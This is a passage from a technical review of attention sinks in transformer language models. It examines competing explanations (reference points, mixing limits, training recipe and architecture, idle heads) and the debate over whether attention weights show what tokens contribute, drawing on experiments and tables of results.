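For Gemma, the experiment makes the earlier concern more serious. If Gemma was always trained with BOS first, the comparison was between a working model and one that had largely stopped working.

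### The sink as a reference point

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, argue that the sink has a different stabilising role, which is to provide the fixed point that tokens need to orient their vectors. They describe three arrangements and link them to how models encode position. Llama, Mistral and Gemma use the first token as a single reference point. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 use several tokens, including commas. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa use markers at both ends of the text.

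The evidence for separate arrangements is uneven. Ruscio and colleagues counted an average of 1.23 reference tokens in Qwen2.5 7B and 1.00 in Llama 3.2 3B, a small difference between a supposedly distributed system and a centralised one. Their analyses also mostly describe patterns in weights and vectors, and don't show that changing the sink makes the other tokens lose their orientation.

Ruscio and colleagues' explanation for the first token's advantage is also doubtful. They argue that the first token is a natural anchor because rotary encoding leaves only its query and key unrotated. But rotation affects the score between two tokens only through the difference between their angles. Numbering the positions from 100 instead of 0 would leave every attention weight unchanged, so an angle of zero cannot by itself favour the first token.

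In their conference slides, Ruscio and colleagues add that attention in Pythia models departs from random noise within the first eight training steps. They take this to mean that the reference frame forms before the model learns language. However, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tracked two Pythia models through training and found that sinks emerged only around step 1,000, so the structure at step eight must be something other than the sink.

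### Compressed middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect sinks with a drop in the variety of representations in the middle layers of language models. To measure variety, they stack all the token vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction's share is $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$, and the entropy of these shares, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, is low when one direction dominates. Unlike attention entropy, this entropy is computed from the representations rather than the attention weights.

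In six models, the entropy dropped at the same depth where BOS developed a massive activation and heads began to use it as a sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to BOS. The BOS vector then stayed fairly normal in length, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the proportion of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. This test is more precise than deleting BOS because the token stays in the text. It shows that the massive activation causes both the entropy drop and the sinks, but not that the model needs the sinks to prevent over-mixing.

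Compression in this sense is also different from over-mixing. Let $M$ be the squared length of BOS's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with BOS. If BOS's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others, then one direction has at least 99.9% of the total, even if the words' vectors have nothing in common. The low entropy may therefore reflect little more than the length of one vector, just as a large sink share can dominate attention entropy. To find out whether the words themselves have become alike, one would have to repeat the calculation without BOS.

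Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that a model works in three stages: early layers mix information broadly, sinks halt the mixing in the middle layers, and late layers attend to a few specific tokens. They measure mixing by average attention entropy, but entropy is zero both for a head that always attends to the previous token, which moves information at every step, and for a head that always attends to the current token, which moves none. A better measure would use the weight on other ordinary tokens, $1 - s - a_{ii}$, together with the length of their value vectors.

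They also found that sinks in the middle layers were stronger on some prompts than on others. Unlike the model's depth, idle heads can explain this variation, as Llama's head for code illustrates.

### Is mixing a separate explanation?

If the mixing view is right, a high sink share mainly reflects a model's depth, the length of its training texts and its need for stable representations. Two models of the same design, trained on texts about different subjects, could have the same share, so the share would not indicate what either model predicts after a phrase or associates with a social group.

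This view is hard to separate from the idle-head view because an idle head also mixes nothing. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating them in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. They measured how similar in direction the tokens' vectors were in four language models. When they replaced the heads' actual attention with uniform attention, the vectors became considerably more similar, as the mixing view predicts. Value vectors could in principle counteract the averaging, but few heads met the condition under which the theory guarantees this.

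A head can also stop mixing without a sink, by making every token attend to itself. In Gemma 7B, 9.5% of heads put at least 40% of their attention on the current token, compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. The need to limit mixing therefore does not explain why sinks are so much more common than this pattern. Súkeník and colleagues point out that a token attending to itself still receives an update. They prove that, under certain conditions, a head that has to add nothing must use the sink. Sinks may also be easier to learn. In an idealised case with 100 tokens, the training penalty on large weights is ten times as high for making tokens attend to themselves as for a sink. On this evidence, reduced mixing looks more like a useful consequence of heads adding nothing than a separate reason for sinks.

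Barbero and colleagues go further and call sinks necessary for learning from long contexts. An experiment by Qiu and colleagues counts against this. Their gated model, which had almost no sink, scored 58.8 on a benchmark with texts of 128,000 tokens, while the model without a gate scored 31.7, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Long contexts therefore don't require sinks, though the gate may limit mixing instead.

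A high sink share doesn't always mean little mixing, either. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a sink can collect information from the whole image and pass it on. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports such sinks in the deeper layers of DINOv2, an image model. They had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token. In earlier layers, the sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Giving these early-layer sinks an ordinary value vector substantially changed the model's final representations, even though it left the attention weights in the same head unchanged. This favours the idle-head view for those sinks, because it shows that their near-zero output matters.

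A similar test in a language model could move each head's sink attention to the current token. Mixing would stay equally low, but the head would no longer be silent. If the model still predicted well, limiting mixing would be enough to explain what the sink does. A large rise in loss would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the heads need to stay silent or only that such outputs never occurred in training.

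## The view that sinks reflect the training recipe and architecture

On a fifth view, the proportion of heads with sinks depends mostly on the training settings, the loss function and the attention formula, and much less on the subject matter of the training texts. In Barbero and colleagues' training runs, for example, putting BOS at the front of every training text raised that proportion from 28% to 91% without improving predictions.

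### Changing one setting at a time

Gu and colleagues tested this by training a small language model many times with different settings. It had ten layers of eight heads and about 60 million parameters, not counting the vectors for its vocabulary. The standard run lasted 20,000 steps and used 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. By the end, the sink metric, the percentage of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3, was 18.18%.

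| Change to the standard run | Sink metric, first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay 0.1) | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Weight decay 0 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| Weight decay 5 | 0.01% | 5.24 |
| Extra key in each head, with a value vector of zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights free to sum to any number | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to one | 30.24% | 3.74 |

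Weight decay is a penalty that pulls a network's parameters towards zero. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubled the sink metric, although the training text stayed the same and the loss rose only slightly. At 5, the model hardly learned anything and formed no sinks. Súkeník and colleagues calculated that a sink requires smaller parameters than making every token attend to itself, which fits the increase at moderate settings.

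A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, delayed and weakened the sinks, even when Gu and colleagues added steps to compensate. Changing only the batch size had no effect. Sinks formed under all six position-encoding schemes they tried, including no encoding, with sink metrics between 18% and 36%.

The last three rows of the table concern the attention formula. When Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero, 73% of heads formed a sink on that key and none formed one on the first token. They then replaced the zero vector with fixed vectors of increasing length. At the greatest length, only 1.5% of heads formed a sink on the extra key, and 26% formed one on the first token. The heads were therefore more likely to use the extra key as a sink when it added nothing to their output, which supports the idle-head view.

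The two sigmoid runs show that sinks depend more on the sum of the attention weights than on the exponential in softmax. Sinks vanished when each token's weights could sum to any number and returned when they had to sum to one. In the billion-parameter models, the sink metric was 45.11% for softmax and 2.46% for the unconstrained sigmoid, with losses of 3.07 and 3.10, respectively.

In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key has a smaller norm than other tokens' keys, but it scores highly with most queries because its alignment with them more than compensates. A direction that aligns with most queries, regardless of which words they come from, can't carry much information about any of them.

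Gu and colleagues also found that the sink metric hardly changed across the Pile's 17 kinds of text. Because the metric counts sinks over all heads, it can stay the same even when individual heads respond differently, such as the Llama head that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia.

### Different sinks from the same text

Larger experiments also produced different sinks from the same training data. In *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on educational web pages, with and without BOS. After 20 billion tokens, the sink metric was 36% with BOS and 10% without it. After 100 billion tokens, it was 77% with BOS and 80% without it. Both kinds of model scored about the same on standard tests at both points, so the early gap mostly reflected how quickly each kind formed sinks.

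Peng and colleagues attribute the delay to the prediction at the first position. With BOS there, the model always has to predict how often each word begins a text. Without BOS, the right prediction depends on the first word, and they argue that learning it interferes with forming the sink. If so, leaving this prediction out of the loss should help sinks form. When they tried this at three learning rates, the metric fell by 4 and 13 points at two and rose by 24 at the third, which is weak support.

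They also compared a standard model with two others. One had the gate that lets heads discard their output. The other reserved 16 coordinates of every token's vector for marking the first position and set them to zero at every other position, so that the network could always recognise the first token.

| Model | Sink metric, 20 billion tokens | Average test accuracy | Sink metric, 100 billion tokens | Average test accuracy |
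|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54% | 52.3% | 86% | 61.6% |
| Gated | 0.5% | 54.6% | 2% | 61.6% |
| Reserved coordinates | 71% | 54.6% | 93% | 61.1% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that forming a sink early helps training, but their gated model had almost no sinks and did as well as the model with the most. Kim and colleagues similarly found, in a smaller pair of models, that attention to the first token grew sharply in the middle and late layers of the ungated model and stayed much lower throughout training in the gated one.

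Most of these comparisons rest on one run per setting, so some of the differences may be chance. Peng and colleagues trained two standard models with BOS on 20 billion tokens, using the same data, learning rate and random seed. The only difference they list is that one model's feed-forward layers were about 9% wider. That model's sink metric was 54%, compared with 36% for the other.

### Recognising the first position from the causal mask

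If the training recipe determines the sink, a network must be able to form one without using the meaning of the first word. The circuit that Peng and colleagues describe does this with the causal mask, which lets the first position attend only to itself. Every later position averages over several positions, which tends to make its attention output a shorter vector.

To estimate how much shorter, they assume that all value vectors have length 1 and share a common direction. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between each vector and that direction, and $p_i$ are the attention weights, the expected squared length of the output $c$ is

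$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token attends only to itself, with a weight of 1, so its output has length 1. When attention is spread evenly over $n$ tokens, the sum of the squared weights is $1/n$, and the squared length of the output falls towards $\alpha^2$ as $n$ grows. In Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the average length fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. With $\alpha^2 = 0.45$, the formula reproduces the overall drop but predicts 0.74 at the second position, lower than the measured 0.82, presumably because real attention isn't evenly spread.

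The first two positions differ by only 6%, and the next feed-forward layers have to amplify that difference. Removing single heads from the first layer did not weaken the signal, so Peng and colleagues attribute it to many heads that average broadly rather than to the few that attend to neighbouring words.

A test by Gu and colleagues supports the idea that this circuit works only if the tokens it averages differ. They used texts made of one repeated token. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, so nothing distinguished the first position, and the sink metric fell to zero in LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Mistral. It was still 62% in GPT2-XL, which has another way of detecting the first position.

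To see when the circuit forms, Peng and colleagues followed a model during training that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any given token. The sink first appeared in deeper layers. It then spread over several of the first positions in the early layers before settling on the first one. By the end of training, the circuit was concentrated in the first two layers, and they suggest using this concentration as a sign of how far training has progressed.

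*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found a similar order in smaller models. The first sink in OLMo 1B appeared in layer 4 after 10 billion tokens, and layer 2 had none until 264 billion. In OLMoE, sinks appeared in the middle layers after 20 billion tokens but took 2.5 trillion to reach layer 2. Pythia 1B never formed any in its first four layers. Checkpoints of the same model can therefore have very different sink shares.

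The input can still affect the circuit after training. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that sinks in Qwen3-8B form mainly near layer 3 or layer 7, depending on the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, sinks were already present at the first layer measured. The causal mask is the same for every prompt, so it can't by itself account for the variation in Qwen.

### Recognising the first position from its embedding

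GPT-2 adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each token's vector to mark its place in the text. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the 124-million-parameter version to this embedding. Their explanation starts with another feature of GPT-2, a fixed vector $b$ that each head adds to every query. If $q_i$ is the query before this addition, the score before scaling is

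$$(q_i + b)\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot k_j + b\cdot k_j$$

The last term does not depend on $i$, so it raises or lowers token $j$'s score by the same amount for every token that attends to it. (GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector to its keys, but that changes all of an attending token's scores equally and has no effect after softmax.) In layers 4 to 11, the last term was much larger for the first token than for any other.

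The first feed-forward network amplifies the position signal by turning the first position embedding into a vector with three extreme coordinates, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The key matrix and the query bias together give heavy weight to these coordinates, so the position signal produces a key that points in nearly the same direction as $b$.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step by altering the model as it processed 300 pieces of ordinary prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the average attention weight that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token. If attention were spread evenly, this average would be about 0.034.

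| Change to the model | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 0.017 |
| Exchange the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Exchange the unprocessed signals instead | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
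| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 |
| Set the key weights for the three extreme coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Do the same for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Erasing the word in the first position changed almost nothing, but replacing its position embedding with the second position's removed the sink. In this model, the sink depends on a token's position, not its identity. The query bias explains only part of the effect, since the first token still received about seven times an even share of attention without it. Skipping every feed-forward network is also a crude test, because it disrupts much more than the sink.

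Other transformers form sinks without query biases, position embeddings or feed-forward networks, so no single part of this circuit is essential. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that training builds sinks from whatever components the architecture provides. This suggests that sinks serve a purpose, which the recipe view alone doesn't explain. A circuit that recognises position can explain how a model forms a sink, but not whether its heads use the sink to abstain or to limit mixing.

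### A loss on every position

The loss function can change how much a model needs a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* tested this with transformers of about a million parameters. Each 96-token input contained four key-value pairs among filler symbols. A question at the end named one key, and the model had to return its value. Here "key" and "value" mean symbols in the text, not the vectors inside a head.

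One version of the model was trained only to predict the answer, while the other was also trained to predict the next token at every position, as language models normally are. Both versions used the same architecture, data and three random seeds.

| | Loss on the answer only | Loss on every position |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention on the first token | 4.9% | 31.6% |
| Highest average in any layer | 6.7% | 63.3% |
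| Averages for the three seeds | 5.1%, 4.6%, 5.0% | 45.5%, 8.9%, 40.5% |
| Correct answers | 33.3% | 32.0% |

The paper compares these shares with 1%, roughly one part in 96. But under a causal mask, early tokens can attend to only a few positions, so evenly spread attention would give the first token an average of 4.4%. By that standard, the model trained on the answer alone had practically no sink, and the other model gave the first token about seven times an even share.

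The paper concludes that the training objective produces the sink, not the architecture. The idle-head view could explain this, since a head that has to contribute to predictions at every position will often have nothing useful to attend to, and many of the filler symbols were random. But the average includes attention from all positions, and the answer-only loss hardly constrains most of them, so their attention may simply have stayed nearly even. Comparing only the attention from the final position, which both losses train, would be a fairer test.

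The nearly equal recall is weak evidence that the sink is unnecessary, since neither model learned the task well. Guessing among the four values in the text would be right 25% of the time. If the models guessed whenever they failed to retrieve the answer, they retrieved it in only about a tenth of cases. The sink share also varied widely between seeds under the full loss, and was 8.9% for one of them. The experiment shows that a loss on every position can produce a large sink in a very small model, but not how much of a large model's sink has this cause.

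### Training only on long contexts

Barbero and colleagues found more sinks in models trained on longer texts and argued that long contexts require them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, because training only on long contexts made the proportion of sinks collapse.

The two designs change the training contexts differently. Barbero and colleagues changed the length of the training pieces, which sets the longest context a model sees. Under a causal mask, a 2,048-token piece still requires predictions from one token, two tokens and so on. About a sixteenth of its predictions use 128 tokens or fewer, compared with all of them in a 128-token piece. Lengthening the pieces therefore adds long contexts and makes short ones rarer, whereas training only on long contexts removes the short ones.

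Both results could hold if sinks help a head work across a wide range of context lengths. A head that attends over anywhere from two to two thousand tokens has to handle more variation than one that always attends over thousands. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also argues that sinks bias heads towards short-range dependencies, a bias that may matter less if the model never has to predict from a short context. The answer-only experiment is consistent with this explanation, since its single prediction always came at the end of the input. But it also removed most of the training signal, so it can't isolate the effect of context length.

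The collapse counts against a general rule that longer contexts need stronger sinks. An experiment could vary the shortest and longest training contexts separately, with the same number of predictions in each run. If sinks depended only on the longest context, removing the short ones would not change them.

### Why softmax training narrows attention

Low attention entropy can also result from the way softmax learns. Suppose the value vectors stay fixed and let $u_j$ be the usefulness of token $j$, meaning how much the loss falls for each unit of attention on it. Training by small steps down the gradient then changes the score $x_j$ at the rate

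$$\frac{dx_j}{dt} = a_j\,(u_j - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_l a_l u_l$$

A token's score rises if the token is more useful than the current weighted average, and it rises faster if the token already has a larger attention weight $a_j$.

Suppose two words are equally useful, with $u = 1$, and a third is useless, with $u = 0$. The head starts with scores of 0.288, 0 and 0, which give the words attention weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The scores of the two useful words, $x_1$ and $x_2$, rise in the ratio of their weights, $a_1 : a_2$, which keeps $e^{-x_1} - e^{-x_2}$ constant at −0.25. The second score can therefore never exceed $\ln 4$, or 1.39, while the first has no upper limit, even though the two words are equally useful.

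| First score | Weight on word 1 | Weight on word 2 | Weight on word 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.288 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.142 | 0.001 | 0.42 |

With enough training, the first word receives nearly all the attention, although the second is just as useful. The entropy falls because of a small initial difference. This counts against the claim that low entropy reveals over-learned words, because attention can narrow to one word even when the data give it no special status.

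The same feedback could concentrate a sink on one token. If several tokens have value vectors near zero, attending to any of them would keep the head's output small, and the token that starts with the most attention would gain more the fastest. If attention is evenly spread at the start, that is the first token, because early tokens have few others to attend to.

The calculation assumes that each extra unit of attention on a useful token lowers the loss by the same amount. In a real model, the benefit shrinks as the prediction improves, and two words may supply different information that a head needs to combine. Softmax training therefore favours low entropy without making every head attend to a single token, and the data still determine which tokens are useful.

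### Data are part of the recipe

On the recipe view, the recipe has to include the training data. When Gu and colleagues limited the data to as little as 50 million tokens but kept the number of training steps the same, the sinks disappeared. These models also overfitted (they did better on their training text than on new text), but after further tests Gu and colleagues concluded that overfitting wasn't the cause.

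They could also move the sink by changing which tokens came first. When they put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every training piece, the sink formed on that token instead of the first. Replacing the opening tokens with random ones had a less obvious effect:

| Positions with random tokens in training | Sink metric, first token | Sink metric, second token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | not reported |
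| First | 27.03% | not reported |
| Second | 20.99% | not reported |
| First and second | 1.98% | 14.08% |

The causal mask was the same in every run, so it can't alone determine where the sink goes. It makes the first position easy to recognise, but the sink may form elsewhere if the training data make another position more suitable. A token that never changes is a good candidate because it is easy to recognise and carries no information about the text. The shift to the second token when the first two tokens are both random is harder to explain, and Gu and colleagues don't give a reason.

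These experiments change the format of the training text more than its content. The sink's position can therefore show that a token was constant in training, but not what the texts said about a person or group. Changing the loss can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues left the first five tokens out of the loss and let them attend to one another, a sink formed on one of the five, though not always the first.

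The predictability of the text, however, may affect the sink share. In the experiment with the tiny retrieval models, each text repeated a pattern of 24 symbols, with some positions replaced at random. The sink share was 9.5% when 15% of positions were randomised and 43.8% when half were. This agrees with the idle-head view, because random text gives heads less to find. But each figure comes from one run, and the share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three runs with identical settings. Gu and colleagues also found the opposite trend, in which sinks tended to disappear as they added more random tokens to the training text.

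Testing whether subject matter affects the share would require training the same architecture on, say, medical articles and legal judgments, with the same format, number of tokens and optimiser settings. Each corpus would need several runs because the share can vary so much between seeds.

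## Whether an attention weight shows what a token contributes

Sink share and attention entropy both come from attention weights, so any conclusion drawn from them about what a model learned depends on how well a token's weight reflects its effect on the output. Researchers began to argue about this in 2019, mostly using small recurrent networks. Later work on transformers complicated the question by showing that different weights can produce the same output and that a token's position can hold information from other parts of the text.

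### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the main experiments, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. An attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and the model made its prediction from that average.

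If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the prediction. Jain and Wallace found that the agreement was generally weak. They then held the word vectors fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but hardly changed the prediction. They found such weights for many texts. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but weights concentrated on uninformative words gave the same 1% probability that the review was positive.

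The agreement was better when each word's vector depended only on that word. In a recurrent network, the vectors of neighbouring words also contain information about "waste", so moving attention from "waste" to a neighbour may lose little of that information.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest weight in a document classifier's last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the decision changed. In their recurrent models, the decision changed for roughly one document in ten. Removing a random weight changed it less often, so the largest weight was some indication of importance. But when they removed weights from largest to smallest until the decision changed, they often had to remove a large share of them. When they ranked the words by gradients instead, they usually needed fewer removals.

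In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that finding a second set of weights that gives the same prediction doesn't make the first set a false explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network computes its weights by the same rule for every text. They therefore trained complete networks to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. On some datasets, the attention could diverge further than on others before the predictions also diverged.

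Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the learned weights were useful. When they forced a network to attend evenly to every word, its F1 score for sorting news articles by topic stayed at about 0.96, so the learned weights added little on that task. For detecting diabetes from medical records, the score fell from about 0.78 to 0.71. They then used a trained network's weights in a simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored about 0.90 with the trained network's weights, 0.86 with even weights and 0.70 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words matter, even though other weights could produce similar predictions.

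The numbers from these experiments apply to networks in which a weighted average feeds almost directly into the prediction. A single weight in a transformer is further removed from the prediction, because a transformer has many layers of heads and each token's own vector passes from layer to layer even if no head attends to it. Other heads may also compensate if the weight changes. But transformers with different attention weights can still predict equally well. Barbero and colleagues' small language models, for example, reached the same loss whether they had few sinks or many.

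Serrano and Smith's removal test is harder to apply to a transformer with a sink. The test would rank the first few tokens of a book as the most important, since Llama-2-13B failed when they were dropped from the cache. Yet Xiao and colleagues could replace those tokens with line breaks with little loss in performance. Removing a sink also increases every other token's contribution, so the test measures the effect of that increase along with the effect of losing the token.

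### Different weights, the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that a head's output often can't determine its weights, even if one knows every value vector. A small example has three words and a sink, with value vectors of two coordinates:

| Token | Value vector | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
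| Word 2 | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Word 3 | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Sink | (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| **Output** | | (0.30, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.30) |

The rest of the network receives exactly the same vector in both cases. But one set of weights has a sink share of 0.45 and an entropy of 1.20 nats, while the other has a sink share of 0.65 and an entropy of 0.93 nats. Word 3 receives the least attention of any word with weights A and the most with weights B.

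This happens because the value vector of word 3 is the sum of the other two words' vectors. In a long text, such overlaps are unavoidable. Suppose one changes the weight on each token $j$ by $\delta_j$. The weights still sum to one and the output stays the same if

$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0$$

With $d$ coordinates in each value vector, these are $d + 1$ equations. If the number of tokens $n$ exceeds $d + 1$, at least $n - d - 1$ independent changes satisfy them all. A head in the version of BERT that Clark and colleagues studied has 64 coordinates, so a 128-token passage allows at least 63 such changes. The changes are limited in size because no weight can fall below zero.

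Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weight pattern that cannot affect the output. In the example, both sets of weights give effective weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The sink's weight of 0 is reasonable because its value vector is zero. But word 3 has the largest effective weight, even though the head took very little from it with weights A. Effective attention therefore describes the output but can't show which tokens supplied it.

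The argument covers all conceivable weights, but a head can't produce all of them. For a given text, the keys are fixed, and the head can change its weights only by changing the query. A query with 64 coordinates can vary the weights in at most 64 independent ways. Keeping a 64-coordinate output the same imposes 64 conditions, which generally leave no way to change the weights gradually. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, since a set of weights can be mathematically possible without being one the model can produce. A differently trained model could still reach the same output with a different sink share, so two models with different shares may still have heads that pass on the same information.

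### What a position holds in later layers

Knowing how much each value vector contributes still wouldn't show how much the word at that position contributes, because every layer adds information from other tokens to a token's vector. Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's vectors remained largely identifiable as the original tokens but also contained a lot of information from the rest of the input.

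The word a head attends to can be misleading on its own. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads over many texts. The tool breaks down attention scores into features, patterns in the model's internal activity that researchers can often match to a meaning. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, gave 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". On an attention map, "a" looks like a sink because it draws a lot of attention and means almost nothing.

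But the position of "a" held a feature for Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the feature there. The later head tends to link a place with something that does not belong with it. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

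To test the explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, and the median across the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The head therefore responds to whether the country matches, though the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 suggests that something else about Ivory Coast matters too. Because these replacements changed the word that attends and left "a" as it was, removing the Zambia feature from "a" would test more directly whether that feature attracts the attention.

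A position can look like a sink in an attention map when another head has stored something useful there. Distinguishing it from a real sink requires examining the vector at that position as well as the word. The vectors also matter for low-entropy words in hate-speech detectors, since a word that attends to only one neighbour could still be drawing on the whole sentence through that neighbour's vector.

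### Sinks that mark groups of tokens

A sink can also affect later layers while carrying no information about any word. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) describe how a group of tokens attends to a sink, which adds the same vector to each of them. Later layers can then use this vector to identify the group. The paper compares the process to biologists catching, tagging and releasing fish.

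They prove that a two-layer transformer can use this mechanism to average only the numbers that come after a [SEP] marker. Each token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for the tag. For the input 5, 7, [SEP], 2, 4, with a large tag of 100, the network works like this:

| Token | Input vector | After the first layer | Weight from the last token in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | 0 |
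| 7 | (7, −1) | (7, 0) | 0 |
| [SEP] | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 99) | 0.5 |

In the first layer, the numbers 2 and 4 put nearly all their attention on [SEP], which marks them by adding 100 to their second coordinate. The earlier numbers can't attend to [SEP], so they stay unmarked. In the second layer, the last token attends evenly to the marked numbers and produces their average, 3. An attention map of the first layer would show all later tokens attending to an uninformative marker. This would look like the "no-op" that Clark and colleagues described, but the answer depends on that attention.

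The construction proves that sinks can work this way, but the evidence that real models do so is weaker. Zhang and colleagues examined a layer 3 head with two sinks in Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft. The head's outputs formed two clusters according to which sink each token attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. This shows that the mark persists, though part of the later grouping could have another cause, because neighbouring tokens also tend to share a topic and a position in the text.

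Zhang and colleagues pruned Phi-3, setting many of its parameters to zero to shrink it. They compared three methods, each of which compressed the model by 50%. One of them, OATS, preserves simple patterns that extend across a whole weight matrix, and it kept sinks that the other two destroyed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the three compressed models performed similarly without worked examples in the prompt. The OATS model's advantage grew as the researchers added up to five examples, which fits the idea that a model uses marks to keep examples apart. However, pruning alters the whole network, so the other two methods may have damaged the use of examples in ways besides destroying sinks. A more precise test would subtract the shared mark from the tokens and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

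This account seems to conflict with the short value vectors that Gu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues measured, because the construction gives [SEP] a value vector of length 100 and the numbers value vectors of length 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two findings concern different sinks. They keep the earlier explanations for the first token, which are that it lets a head switch off or supplies a constant bias, and apply their own to sinks that appear later and depend on the prompt.

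The causal mask is another reason to treat the first token and punctuation marks separately. The first token can't attend to any later text, but a full stop can attend to the sentence before it and pass on information from it. This might explain a result in the revised version of *Attention Sinks* (2025), which used probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's vectors, to detect meaningful information in punctuation marks, such as whether a statement is true. A probe can show that information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires a further experiment.

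### Putting information into the first token

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the first token receives information from the rest of the input, mainly in vision-language models, which process images and text together. Normally the vector at the first position, which they call BOS, was almost the same for every input, so the first token in an unmodified vision-language model with a causal mask doesn't carry global information about the image or the question.

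Zhu and colleagues change the attention mask in one layer while the model reads the prompt. In that layer, BOS can attend to all the image and text tokens, while every other token keeps its normal causal mask. The model then generates its answer as usual. To check whether BOS had become specific to its input, they matched its vector against the average vectors of 500 inputs. Random guessing would find the right input 0.2% of the time. At the best layer, the match was correct for about 68% of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

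Attention to BOS fell in every setting Zhu and colleagues examined, by between 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 52 in Qwen3-VL. In the Gemma models, most of this attention moved to the image, whereas in Qwen3-VL it moved to the question and instructions. The accuracy comparisons are between changed and unchanged models that were both prompted to reason step by step. In the four vision-language models, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher with the change. On four text benchmarks, the average score was 4.7 points higher in Llama and 2.8 in Gemma 3 12B. Results on individual tests were mixed, and Zhu and colleagues used held-out questions to choose the best layer separately for each model and benchmark.

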